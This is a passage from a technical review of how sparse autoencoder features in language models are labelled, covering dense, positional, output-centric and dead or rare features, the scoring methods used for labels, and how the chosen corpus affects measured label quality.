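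At least one pair seems to regulate how certain the model is. Just before the unembedding, RMSNorm divides the model's activations by their overall size. A large component in the quasi-nullspace adds to that size without directly affecting the scores, so the division shrinks everything else and brings the scores closer together. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 4 and 0. The first token then has a probability of 98%. If a nullspace component doubles the overall size, the scores become 2 and 0, and the probability falls to 88%. The entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, rises from 0.13 to 0.53 bits.

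To check this mechanism, the researchers held the activation along each of these features' directions constant and measured how the entropy of the model's predictions changed. Some features had a much larger effect than 50 random features, and feature 14325 had the largest. Removing the direction it shares with its partner, feature 13748, lowered the entropy. The effect became much smaller when the researchers kept the RMSNorm divisor at its original value, as the mechanism predicts. The pair's combined activation also correlated strongly with entropy on ordinary text.

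This pair can be described briefly, and with fairly good support, as representing how uncertain the model is about the next token. But no explainer is likely to infer this from a set of excerpts, because uncertainty can be high in the middle of a recipe, a contract or a poem. Other nullspace features had almost no effect on entropy, and what they do remains unknown.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that labelling any feature from its activations assumes it has a semantic explanation and overlooks the computational role it may have. They instead analyse the weights of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, without any activating text, and check their claims by removing features from the model.

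#### Meaningful-word features

Meaningful-word features come closest to having an ordinary label. Sun and colleagues ran the model on 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of English text with every word tagged by grammatical class, and measured how well a word's class predicts whether a feature fires. Single classes such as verbs were poor predictors, but a broad group of nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs reached an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense features in the early layers.

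Because this prediction is a plain yes or no, the AUC equals $(R+1-q)/2$, as accuracy does in a balanced detection test, but a given score means much more for a dense feature. Let the label's recall $R$ be 0.8, and let it fit a share $q$ of 0.2 of the inactive tokens. If the feature fires on 30% of tokens, the label's precision is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2}\approx 0.63$$

For a feature that fires on 100 tokens per million, the same score would mean a precision of 0.04%. A label with a moderately good score can therefore be usable when the feature is dense.

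The label "meaningful words" is over-broad for feature 15089 in layer 2. This feature fires on words that carry much of the meaning, but its opposite, feature 13092, fires on proper nouns as well as function words such as "the" and "in". A label that leaves out proper nouns might fit feature 15089 better.

#### Principal-component features

Sun and colleagues found that one pair of opposite dense features reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction in which the model's activations vary most. The other dense features lie mostly outside even the top five components, which suggests that dense features don't exist only to reconstruct the directions of greatest variance. When the researchers varied the size and sparsity of the dictionary in layer 12, the features aligned with the top components persisted but did not become much more numerous.

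This answers part of the objection to the retraining experiment, since high variance alone may account for one pair of dense features but does not account for the rest. However, the result gives little information about what the pair represents. Identifying a direction in the activations as the first principal component does not show what changes in the text or in the model's behaviour along it.

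### Dense features in a very large dictionary

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the ten most frequent of 30 million features in a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of parts of the model's layers from their inputs. The researchers found plausible interpretations for six of the ten, mostly about grammar and how text is divided into tokens. One fires on content words, which closely matches the meaningful-word class. Others fire on newlines, commas, places where a sentence is unlikely to end, and possible ends of sentences or clauses.

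The researchers were surprised that such features survived in so large a dictionary, because larger dictionaries usually split broad features into narrower ones. They took the features' survival as a sign that all ten might have an interpretable role. But they inspected the features by hand and asked readers to treat the results as preliminary, so "plausible" here does not mean the labels passed a test of precision and recall.

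They found no opposite pairs. The features for content words, newlines and commas had a similarity of about 0.5 to one another, and the two features for the ends of sentences, which are the closest to opposites in meaning, had a similarity of only −0.14. Anthropic points out that an SAE describes the model's activations while a transcoder describes changes to them, so there is no reason to expect the same geometry. The pairs probably result from how SAEs represent quantities with two ends, and are not a property of all features that fire often.

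### Which dense features lack a label?

Dense features for commas, newlines or meaningful words can be labelled from text excerpts. The pair of features that tracks the model's uncertainty is unlabellable from excerpts alone, but it can be described concisely if the evidence also includes measurements of the model's output.

Context-binding features are harder to classify. The short label "the topic that is active at the moment" may describe what they do, and it could help a scorer predict where a feature will switch on or off in a new document. But the label doesn't specify which of two topics activates which feature of the pair, so no scorer can use it to predict where the feature fires without also seeing some of the activations in that document.

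The principal-component pair and many of the nullspace features have a known location in the model's activations but no known meaning. Most of the others do not belong to any class. Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy combinations of sparse features. Their classification covers one model with one dictionary per layer. In the earlier example, where dense features make up 10% of the features active at an average token, more than 5% of the active features would have no explanation of any kind.

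If some of these high-frequency features are mixtures of quantities that are always present, a better explainer would not help, because no single feature has a meaning of its own. Researchers would first have to find the quantities within the shared subspace, then label those.

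## Which features follow a simple rule that text excerpts do not show?

Some features have a short, exact description that an explainer misses because the excerpts leave out what the feature depends on. Suppose a feature fires on every token from the 200th in a text onwards. That rule has perfect precision and recall, but an explainer given 32-token excerpts has only ordinary prose with nothing in common to work from. Paulo and colleagues ran their model on passages of 256 tokens, so an excerpt could come from the start, middle or end of a passage.

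If a feature fires on tokens from the 200th onwards, even the correct label would fail the usual detection test. The scorer sees only excerpts and cannot tell where each one stood in the full text, so it has to guess, and the label scores about 0.5. The feature is unlabellable from excerpts alone, but it would be easy to label if each activation came with the token's position.

### Position in the text

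Position rules are easiest to find at the start of a model. Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, studied an SAE trained on the activations that enter the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Each activation is the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token and one for its position in the text. The model has not yet added information from other tokens, so a feature can depend only on the token and its position.

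With an encoder of the kind described in the first section, the value that enters the ReLU for a token with list $\mathbf{t}$ at position $n$ is

$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{t}+\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}_n+c_i$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ contains the encoder weights of feature $i$, $\mathbf{p}_n$ is the list for position $n$, and $c_i$ is a constant. Calculating the middle term for all 1,024 positions that GPT-2 accepts shows how the feature depends on position without running any text. If the term is large for the first ten positions and strongly negative for the rest, the label is "the first ten tokens". This shortcut fails in later layers, where the model has mixed in information from other tokens. There, researchers have to run text through the model and record where each token stood.

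Sun and colleagues did this for the dense features of Gemma 2 2B, using 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. At every token, they measured how far the model's activations pointed along each feature's direction. They used this value rather than the feature's activation because they suspected that the direction carries information about position even when the feature is below its threshold. They calculated the rank correlation between this value and the token's distance from the start of the passage, from the last newline (a stand-in for the start of a paragraph) and from the last full stop (a stand-in for the start of a sentence).

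A rank correlation of 1 means the value always rises with distance, and −1 means it always falls. Sun and colleagues chose their cut-off of 0.4 because it separated groups of features that stood out from the rest. This cut-off is fairly low. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation in ranks ($0.4^2=0.16$), so a feature that barely passes may follow position loosely. The test can also miss features with an exact rule. For example, a feature that fires only in the middle of each passage would have a correlation near zero, because its value rises and then falls.

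Layer 5 has clear examples of features that track position in a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Feature 4341 responds at the beginnings of sentences, feature 8680 responds at the beginnings of paragraphs, and feature 697 follows the distance from the start of the text. Feature 4341 also responds strongly to topic sentences, so even these features need careful labels. Features that track position in sentences and paragraphs are common before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text appear throughout the model. Sun and colleagues think position is always useful to the model, because predicting a full stop requires information about how far into the sentence the text is.

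They also checked whether feature 8680 counts tokens since the last newline. When they added newlines that changed the layout but did not begin a new paragraph, the feature did not respond to them, so "start of a paragraph" is a better label than the over-broad "text after a newline". A correlation on ordinary text could not have distinguished these labels, because most newlines in such text begin a paragraph.

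An excerpt is less likely to reveal a feature's rule when the rule depends on a longer distance in the text. A 32-token excerpt often includes the start of a sentence, so an explainer could in principle detect that a feature fires just after full stops. The excerpt includes the start of a paragraph less often, and it almost never shows how far into the document it appeared.

A simple count can flag such features before anyone writes a label. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of SAEs with fewer parameters, compares how varied a feature's tokens are with how varied their positions are. It measures both with entropy,

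$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the feature's activations that fall on token $j$, or at position $j$. One feature fires mostly on full stops and newlines, and the entropy of its tokens is 1.45 bits, as if it chose among about three equally common tokens ($2^{1.45}\approx 2.7$). For another feature the figure is 6.32 bits, equivalent to about 80 tokens. It fires on "Every", "Buy" and the first part of "Serum", which have no meaning in common. But the entropy of its positions is low, because it fires at the beginnings of sentences. A standard SAE contained a feature with almost the same activations, so the rule is not a peculiarity of the new design.

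Nobody has measured what share of a whole dictionary's features track position. Sun and colleagues tested only dense features, but a sparse feature could also track position, for example by firing only on the first token of a document.

### Features that rebuild very large activations

Position also matters for a small group of features whose removal does a great deal of damage. Language models produce *massive activations*, values far larger than the rest, at a few tokens, which then receive much of the attention from other tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that these values can dominate everything else an SAE has to reconstruct. In the middle layers of ten models, the first principal component accounts for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in activations. In Pythia-1.4B, the value along this component correlates with the overall size of the activation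 at above 0.999.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the massive activations are mainly at the first token. Leaving that token out reduced the share of variation along the first principal component from 97% to 3%. The SAE used 62 features to rebuild that direction, and they fire almost exclusively on the first token, so "the first token of the text" is a good short label for where they fire. The same rule would not work for Qwen 2.5 7B, where the share stays at 99.7% without the first token.

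An SAE often rebuilds the direction from many features rather than giving it a single one. Each feature points only partly along the direction, and the parts that point elsewhere cancel out. Every dictionary in the study had between 38 and 106 such features, about 1% of those that fire. Removing one breaks the cancellation, which helps explain why the damage is so large.

The researchers tested how well labels work for these high-damage features. For each of eight models, they took the 100 features whose removal most increased the model's prediction error and 100 random ones. One language model wrote a one-sentence label for each feature from up to 30 excerpts, and another used the label to estimate whether the feature fires at the end of each test excerpt. The table gives the AUC for telling activating excerpts from random inactive ones, where guessing scores 0.5.

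| Model | Most damaging, Qwen labels | Random, Qwen labels | Most damaging, Mistral labels | Random, Mistral labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
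| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

In the first five models, Qwen's labels for the most damaging features were little better than guesses. Mistral's labels for these features were better, but still worse than its labels for random features. Qwen and Mistral swapped the roles of explainer and scorer, so the difference between their results could come from either role.

Llama shows no such gap, possibly because its excerpts reveal the rule. Each excerpt contained the tested token and up to 32 tokens before it, so an excerpt for the first token had nothing before it, which made the token's position obvious.

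The researchers also trained new SAEs after removing the first principal component from the activations. In the same five models, Qwen's labels for the most damaging features in these SAEs scored between 0.72 and 0.76. The new SAEs had learned different features, so this does not show that the original features could have been labelled well. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most damaging features in an ordinary SAE had no counterpart in another training run. Like mixed dense features, these may have no individual meaning, even if the signal they rebuild together has a short description, such as "how large the activation is". Comparing each feature's direction with the first principal component would be an easy way to identify the features in this group.

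### Formatting and spelling

A feature that fires on full stops is easy to label because the marked token shows the rule. A formatting rule is harder to spot when the marked token is blank space, or when the feature fires on whatever word follows a break. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the labels of 50 features of Gemma 2 2B by hand and found that the label EleutherAI's software wrote for feature 20 was a long list of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks.

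An explainer would be more likely to find the rule if the excerpts displayed each newline as a visible symbol. To confirm the rule, researchers could join two paragraphs from an activating excerpt and see whether the feature stops firing. They would also need to run the opposite test, as Sun and colleagues did, by adding newlines where no paragraph begins. The feature would fire in that test if it responds to the newline character, but not if it responds to the change of paragraph.

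Spelling rules are different because the excerpt contains all the information needed to find them. Feature 36 fires on tokens that end in "u", but its label was "short substrings". A person who read a list of the marked tokens could probably find the pattern, but the explainer receives each token as a single unit and has no direct access to its letters. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that current models have difficulty recognising letter patterns from a few examples.

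The label "short substrings" is over-broad because it also covers tokens such as "in" and "ing". Spelling out the marked tokens letter by letter might be enough for an explainer to find a better label. Another approach is to run every token in the vocabulary through the model, then sort the tokens that activate the feature according to their endings. This would give the precision and recall of the label "ends in 'u'" over the vocabulary, although a feature may behave differently when a token appears in a sentence.

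The number of features that follow a formatting or spelling rule is unknown. Two of the 50 labels were factually wrong, including the one for feature 36, but two is too few for a useful estimate. Counting wrong labels would also miss features whose spelling rule the explainer found.

### The next token

Some features are easier to describe by what they make the model write. For example, the alphabet features of Sun and colleagues raise or lower the scores of many next tokens that share a first letter. The first-letter features that Chanin and colleagues used to study absorption concern the first letter of the current token.

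An excerpt usually shows the token that came next, but not the other tokens to which the model gave some probability. Feature 15287 in layer 25 is associated with the letter R and fires on 16% of tokens. Suppose that 4% of the tokens in a corpus begin with R. Even if the feature fires before every one of them, at least three quarters of its activations (12 of every 16) come before a token that begins with something else.

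Multiplying the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix shows the rule, because it gives the feature's effect on the score of every token in the vocabulary. Of the 100 tokens whose scores feature 15287 shifts most one way (up or down), 98 begin with R. Some alphabet features promote tokens that begin with their letter and others suppress them, so the label also has to specify which.

Layer 25, the model's final layer, has 114 alphabet features, about 0.7% of the 16,384 in its dictionary. Only 21 of them are dense, but these make up 20% of the layer's dense features. No other layer has dense alphabet features. Some of the sparser ones in layer 25 have narrower rules. Feature 30 covers tokens that begin with T and fires on 16% of text, while feature 357 covers mostly tokens that begin with "Br" and fires on 0.6%.

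Other output-centric features predict the subject of the next token. In the study by Parkhamchuk and Payne, a human expert found that feature 11 predicts a next token related to applications. A label describing this prediction scored 55% on detection, barely above chance. The automatic label, which described the text on which the feature fires, scored 85.5%.

The second label scores higher because detection tests only whether a scorer can recognise activating text. To use the first label, the scorer would have to work out from an excerpt what another model predicts will come next. The automatic label helps to predict where the feature fires, but it doesn't explain why, and someone who wanted to steer the model would learn little from it about what the feature does.

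Parkhamchuk and Payne judged that 7 of the 50 features (14%) were output-centric but not labelled as such. Because the sample is small, the true share in that dictionary could plausibly be from about 7% to 26%. The figure also depends on the researchers' judgement of when a feature's output describes it better than its input.

### Labels based on output

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, developed two ways to give an explainer this evidence. The first, VocabProj, needs no text. It converts a feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ into a score for every token:

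$$\mathbf{s}=W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{d}_i)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and Norm is the model's final normalisation step. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and writes a label from them.

The second method, TokenChange, measures a feature's effect on the model's output instead of inferring it from the weights. It runs the model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens, fixes the feature at a high activation, and records how the score of each possible next token changes on average. The explainer then receives the tokens whose scores changed the most. This method can capture effects that pass through later layers, which VocabProj skips.

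They compared these labels with ordinary ones, written mainly from the strongest activating examples, in two tests:

- For the *input test*, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label, and five that should not. The label passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five.
- For the *output test*, the researchers strengthen the feature while the model writes short texts, then do the same with two other random features. A judge reads the label and picks the set of texts that matches it. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

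For SAE features in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, ordinary labels passed the output test 49% of the time, while the two kinds of output-based label passed 55% to 57% of the time. Ordinary labels did slightly better on the input test, passing about 57% of the time, compared with 53% for labels based on both kinds of output evidence. Labels that combined input and output evidence did better on both tests than any method alone.

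The input test is lenient towards over-broad labels. If a feature fires on only 20% of sentences that fit its label and never on the others, the label still passes with probability

$$1-0.8^5\approx 0.67$$

because one activation among the five sentences is enough. A pass is therefore evidence that the label has something to do with the feature, not that it is precise. The output test compares a feature with only two others, so a vague label can pass there as well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe its results as fairly noisy.

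They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 SAE features, looking at labels that had passed both tests.

| Relation between the labels | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Each describes a different aspect, and together they give a fuller description | 23% |
| The output-based label is more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

One feature fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance, and it makes words about war more likely. Either fact alone would suggest an incomplete label, such as "business competition" for the first or "war" for the second. Together they point to a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

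The output-based label differed from the ordinary one for 59% of these features. This does not mean that all 59% are output-centric, because a more general label is often just a wider name for the same subject, and when two labels have no clear relation, one of them may be poor. Both output-based methods describe a feature through words in the model's vocabulary, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect them to struggle with position features.

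### Scoring the effect of a feature

Paulo and colleagues had earlier proposed a way to score labels that describe a feature's effect on the model's output. They describe a feature of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. The text on which it fires is hard to describe simply, and its detection score was only 0.6. The feature is active where words about reputation are likely to come next. Describing what it promotes is far easier than describing all such places, which would require an explainer to reproduce much of the model's reasoning.

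Their method, *intervention scoring*, works as follows:

1. They collect 40 passages of 64 tokens in which the feature fires, and cut each one off at the first token that activates it. Ten passages are for the explainer and 30 for the test.
2. They strengthen the feature at the end of each of the explainer's passages. The explainer receives the next tokens whose probability rose the most and writes a label.
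3. For each test passage, the model writes up to eight more tokens, once normally and once with the feature strengthened.
4. The scorer, a language model, reads each continuation and calculates how probable the label is as a description of it.

The score is the average increase in the logarithm of that probability:

$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{label}\mid\text{strengthened text})-\log p(\text{label}\mid\text{normal text})\big]$$

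If the label "reputation" has a probability of 1% after normal text and 4% after strengthened text, the score for that passage is $\log 4\approx 1.39$. A score of zero means the intervention made the label no more likely.

A strong enough push could make any feature look easy to describe, because the model would repeat the same few words whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjust the push for each feature until it changes the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed average amount, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The score reflects both the feature and its label, since features from the trained SAE scored higher than those from an SAE with random weights, and real labels scored higher than labels shuffled among features.

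In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Features whose activating text was harder to describe tended to have effects that were slightly easier to describe. The correlation is too weak for a low fuzzing score alone to be good evidence that a feature is output-centric. The method also does not measure what share of features are output-centric, because the score is continuous and has no set threshold.

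Average intervention scores were also higher in later layers, probably because those are closer to the model's output. In early layers, the scores were low throughout and correlated little with fuzzing scores. An early feature may influence the output only through many later steps, so a list of promoted tokens is less likely to reveal its rule.

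## Can a feature that hardly ever fires be labelled?

Nearly every labelling method described so far starts from text on which the feature fires. But a dead feature never fires on the text examined, and a rare feature fires so seldom that researchers struggle to collect enough examples to write a label and test it.

The boundary between dead and rare depends on how much text the researchers search. If a feature fires on a share $p$ of tokens, independently at each one, the chance that it never fires in $N$ tokens is

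$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

A feature that fires once in ten million tokens on average has a 37% chance of appearing dead because it never fires in a sample of ten million tokens, the sample size that Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues used. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a much looser example of a cut-off, an activation rate below 0.01%. By that standard, a feature that fires 900 times in ten million tokens is dead, although 900 activations are plenty for a label.

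There may be no natural cutoff between very rare features and the rest. Gao and colleagues plotted their features' firing rates on a logarithmic scale and got roughly a single bell curve, with no separate cluster of very rare features. However, their training method intervenes on features that stay inactive for ten million tokens, which may have changed the low end of the curve.

### Why does training leave features dead?

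Training adjusts a feature's encoder weights only on inputs where the feature fires, because when its activation is zero, a small change to those weights usually doesn't change the output. A feature that is inactive on every input therefore stays inactive.

In some models, most features are in this position before training begins, as Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. At the start, the value that enters the ReLU for feature $i$ is

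$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}+\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ contains the feature's encoder weights and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the model's average activation. The first term is the same for every input, and only the second one varies. Suppose one of the numbers in the model's activations is always about 1,000, while the rest vary by about 1. A feature with a weight of −0.01 on that number starts from −10, and the other numbers can't make up the difference, so it never fires. A feature with a weight of +0.01 fires on everything.

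Simon and colleagues measure the problem by $\gamma$, the size of the average activation divided by the size of the variation around it. They derive the share of features that begin permanently below zero:

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $C$ is about 4.26 when the test uses 100,000 inputs. The share is about 0.001% when $\gamma=1$ and 39% when $\gamma=15$. AlphaFold3, a model that predicts molecular structure, has a $\gamma$ of roughly 15. SAEs that keep the $K$ largest activations lose even more features, because the features with the largest constant terms fill the $K$ places on every input.

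Researchers have several ways to revive dead features:

- *Resampling* periodically gives dead features new starting weights, based on inputs that the SAE rebuilds badly.
- An *auxiliary loss* gives dead features a task of their own. In the version by Gao and colleagues, training takes the error $\mathbf{e}$ that the active features leave behind, rebuilds it as $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ from (typically) 512 dead features, and adds $\alpha\lVert\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\rVert^2$ to the main loss, with $\alpha$ usually 1/32. This takes about 10% more compute.
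- *Mean-centering* subtracts $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ from the activations before training, which removes the constant term.

The auxiliary loss helps features that are not among the top $K$, but not those that are always below zero. Features that are always below zero recover only as the SAE learns the average activation. Simon and colleagues found that when $\gamma$ is high, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after two million training steps. Mean-centering alone cut the share of AlphaFold3 features that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5%.

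Revived features can be useful. On the protein model ESM3, a mean-centred SAE recovered more biological concepts than an ordinary one with four times as many features, so the dead features in that case were wasted capacity. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, features may also die because others have already captured the common patterns, leaving them no useful role. If training forces such a feature to fire anyway, it may not respond to anything a label could describe.

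### How many features are dead?

In 2024, dead features were a serious problem in the largest dictionaries.

| Study | Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Templeton and colleagues | 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Templeton and colleagues | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
| Gao and colleagues | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

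The 16-million-feature dictionary had more live features than the 34-million-feature one. The two studies used different models and SAE designs, but training method clearly matters a great deal, since Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die when they took no countermeasures. To prevent this, they used the auxiliary loss and started each feature's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction.

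Newer methods can almost eliminate dead features in SAEs trained on language models. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead features on every language model they tried. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports about 20% dead features in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 features, and close to none with a method that constrains the weights during training. Dead features are harder to avoid in other kinds of model. Settings that leave almost no dead features on GPT-2 leave 72% on AlphaFold3, and within ESM3 the share ranges from 20% to 80% depending on the layer. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), sparser SAEs took much longer to revive their dead features, and some never revived them all.

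### The same feature can be dead in one corpus and live in another

These percentages depend on both the dictionary and the text it is run on. Paulo and colleagues ran SAEs for Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens from two collections, RedPajama and the Pile. The Pile is closer to the SAEs' training text.

| Features in the dictionary | Text | Passage length in tokens | Never fire | Fire fewer than about 200 times |
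|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | RedPajama | 256 | 15% | 30% |
| 131,000 | RedPajama | 1,024 | 5% | Not reported |
| 131,000 | Pile | 256 | 1% | 15% |
| 16,000 | RedPajama | 256 | Not reported | About 10% |

Switching from RedPajama to the Pile reduced the number of dead features by about 18,000 without any change to the SAE. Longer passages had a similar effect. The SAEs were trained on passages of 1,024 tokens, and a feature that depends on something 500 tokens earlier cannot fire in a passage of 256.

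Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary has more features specific to its training data, since more of its features are rare on RedPajama. The difference in dictionary size would produce some of that effect by itself. With about 40 features active at each token, the average feature fires on 0.24% of tokens in the smaller dictionary and 0.03% in the larger one, so more features fall below any fixed count even if none is tied to a particular kind of text. The much lower numbers on the Pile are better evidence for their explanation, because that comparison uses the same dictionary.

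Rare features are also one reason to train large dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary must be to have a feature for it. A feature for a rare concept will seldom fire on general text, even if it works well.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares corpora more directly, although it is mainly about how much label scores vary. The study checked features from SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, on four corpora. The table shows how many features had at least one activating excerpt and how many had the ten that the explainer was supposed to receive.

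| Text | Pythia, at least one | Pythia, ten | Apertus, at least one | Apertus, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | 258 | 143 | 244 | 130 |
| C4 (web pages) | 236 | 134 | 244 | 130 |
| Wikipedia | 215 | 131 | 234 | 128 |
| Computer code | 223 | 133 | 221 | 128 |
| All four | 190 | 121 | 189 | 128 |
| Any of the four | 258 | 143 | 264 | 130 |

About a quarter of the features were missing from at least one collection (68 of 258 for Pythia and 75 of 264 for Apertus). But each collection contained only 10,000 excerpts of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens, so chance could account for many of these absences. A feature that fires on five tokens per million would fire 1.6 times on average in each collection. The probability that it is absent is $e^{-1.6}\approx 0.20$ for any one collection and about 0.59 for at least one of the four. The counts also leave out features that fired only weakly, because a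 feature had to exceed a set activation strength to count as active.

The gaps are much smaller among features with ten excerpts. For Apertus, 128 of those 130 features had ten excerpts in all four collections. Disagreement between corpora therefore mostly affects rare features, whether they are specialised or the samples happened to miss them.

### What do a few examples do to a label?

About half of the features in that study had fewer than ten excerpts, and the explainer wrote labels from whatever there was. The best available measurement of what this does is indirect. Paulo and colleagues varied the number of examples they showed to the explainer and got these median scores:

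| Examples shown | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The loss from using 10 examples instead of 40 is small. However, these features had enough activations to supply 100 more excerpts for the test, so the ten examples came from a large pool. If a rare feature has only ten excerpts, they may well come from two or three documents, which is worse than having ten varied ones.

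Suppose a feature fires on expressions for something happening later than planned, such as "delayed", "postponed" and "put off". Researchers find only five excerpts that activate it, all from one airline's notices, and in each the feature fires on the word "delayed". In a much larger corpus, 20% of the feature's activations concern flights and 50% are on the word "delayed".

| Candidate label | Excerpts it fits | Recall in the larger corpus |
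|---|---|---|
| Flight delays | 5 of 5 | 20% |
| The word "delayed" | 5 of 5 | 50% |
| Something happening later than planned | 5 of 5 | 100% |

The excerpts fit all three labels, but they make the narrowest one look the most convincing. If the feature responded to any delay and the excerpts were independent, the chance that all five would concern flights would be $0.2^5=0.00032$. If it responded only to flight delays, the chance would be 1. Five independent excerpts would therefore favour "flight delays" over the general label by about 3,000 to 1. But these five share a source, so they are closer to a single observation and favour the narrow label by only about 5 to 1. An explainer that treats them as independent will be far too confident in the narrow label.

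Gemini made this mistake with the context-binding feature whose five examples all came from one text. One excerpt about a postponed wedding would rule out the label "flight delays". Taking at most one excerpt from each document and searching several corpora would therefore help more than adding more airline notices.

Having few excerpts also makes the label hard to test. If a label fits all of five new, independent activating excerpts, its true recall could still be as low as 55% (since $0.55^5\approx 0.05$). If it fits all of 100, that lower limit rises to 97%. For a feature that fires once in ten million tokens, collecting the 140 activating excerpts that Paulo and colleagues use (40 for the label and 100 for the test) means searching about 1.4 billion tokens, although one search can serve every feature in the dictionary.

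Writing new text is an easier way to test a rare feature, because a researcher who suspects that it responds to delays can immediately write about delayed weddings, trains and court cases. If the feature has no excerpts, VocabProj could help a researcher choose what to write, since it lists tokens using only the feature's direction. But if training never adjusted that direction, the list may be meaningless.

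### Which features belong in the denominator?

A feature can end up without a label because it never fires, because it fires too rarely for anyone to test a label, or because it fires often but shows no pattern. Only in the last case has labelling had a fair test and failed. A feature that never fires has no activations to describe, so a label's recall is 0/0, which is undefined. If a feature fires too rarely to test a label, we don't know whether it can be labelled.

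The share of features with a good label depends on which of these the researchers count. The table uses the shares that Paulo and colleagues measured in 256-token passages for the larger dictionary. It assumes for illustration that 70% of the testable features, those that fire at least 200 times, get a good label.

| Share with a good label | RedPajama | Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Of all features | 49% | 60% |
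| Of features that fire at least once | 58% | 60% |
| Of testable features | 70% | 70% |

The same dictionary and explainer can thus yield anything from 49% to 70%. Using the same pass rate for both collections is reasonable, since Paulo and colleagues found the active features about equally interpretable on each, with median detection scores of 0.74 on RedPajama and 0.76 on the Pile. The 70% does not cover the features that were left out, which make up 30% of the dictionary on RedPajama.

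The weighted score that Smith and colleagues recommend nearly removes the problem, because rare features add so little to it. The 15% of features that fire between one and about 200 times on RedPajama account for at most 4 million of roughly 400 million activations, or 1%. The score is therefore nearly useless to a researcher looking for a rare concept, whose feature may be among those nobody could test.

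## Would a better labeller or a longer label help?

The standard explainer gets one attempt to write a label of a sentence or two from a few dozen excerpts. If these limits cause most bad labels, an explainer that can run experiments should do better, and so should a person with the same tools. Parkhamchuk and Payne tried both in the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI alignment research.

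### An agent and human experts against the standard software

They began with the first 50 features of a 16,000-feature dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and checked the labels written by Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software. They required each label to account for most of the feature's activations, be one or two brief sentences long, withstand attempts to disprove it, have clear limits and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Of the 50 labels, 19 (38%) failed.

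| Fault | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes the input, although the feature is better described by its output | 7 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

One of the overlong labels listed weekday markers and time ranges in 89 words. The researchers described the same feature in 14 words, as "temporal information in formal event announcements" with some qualifications. Because the sample had only 50 features, the true failure rate in this dictionary could plausibly be from 26% to 52%.

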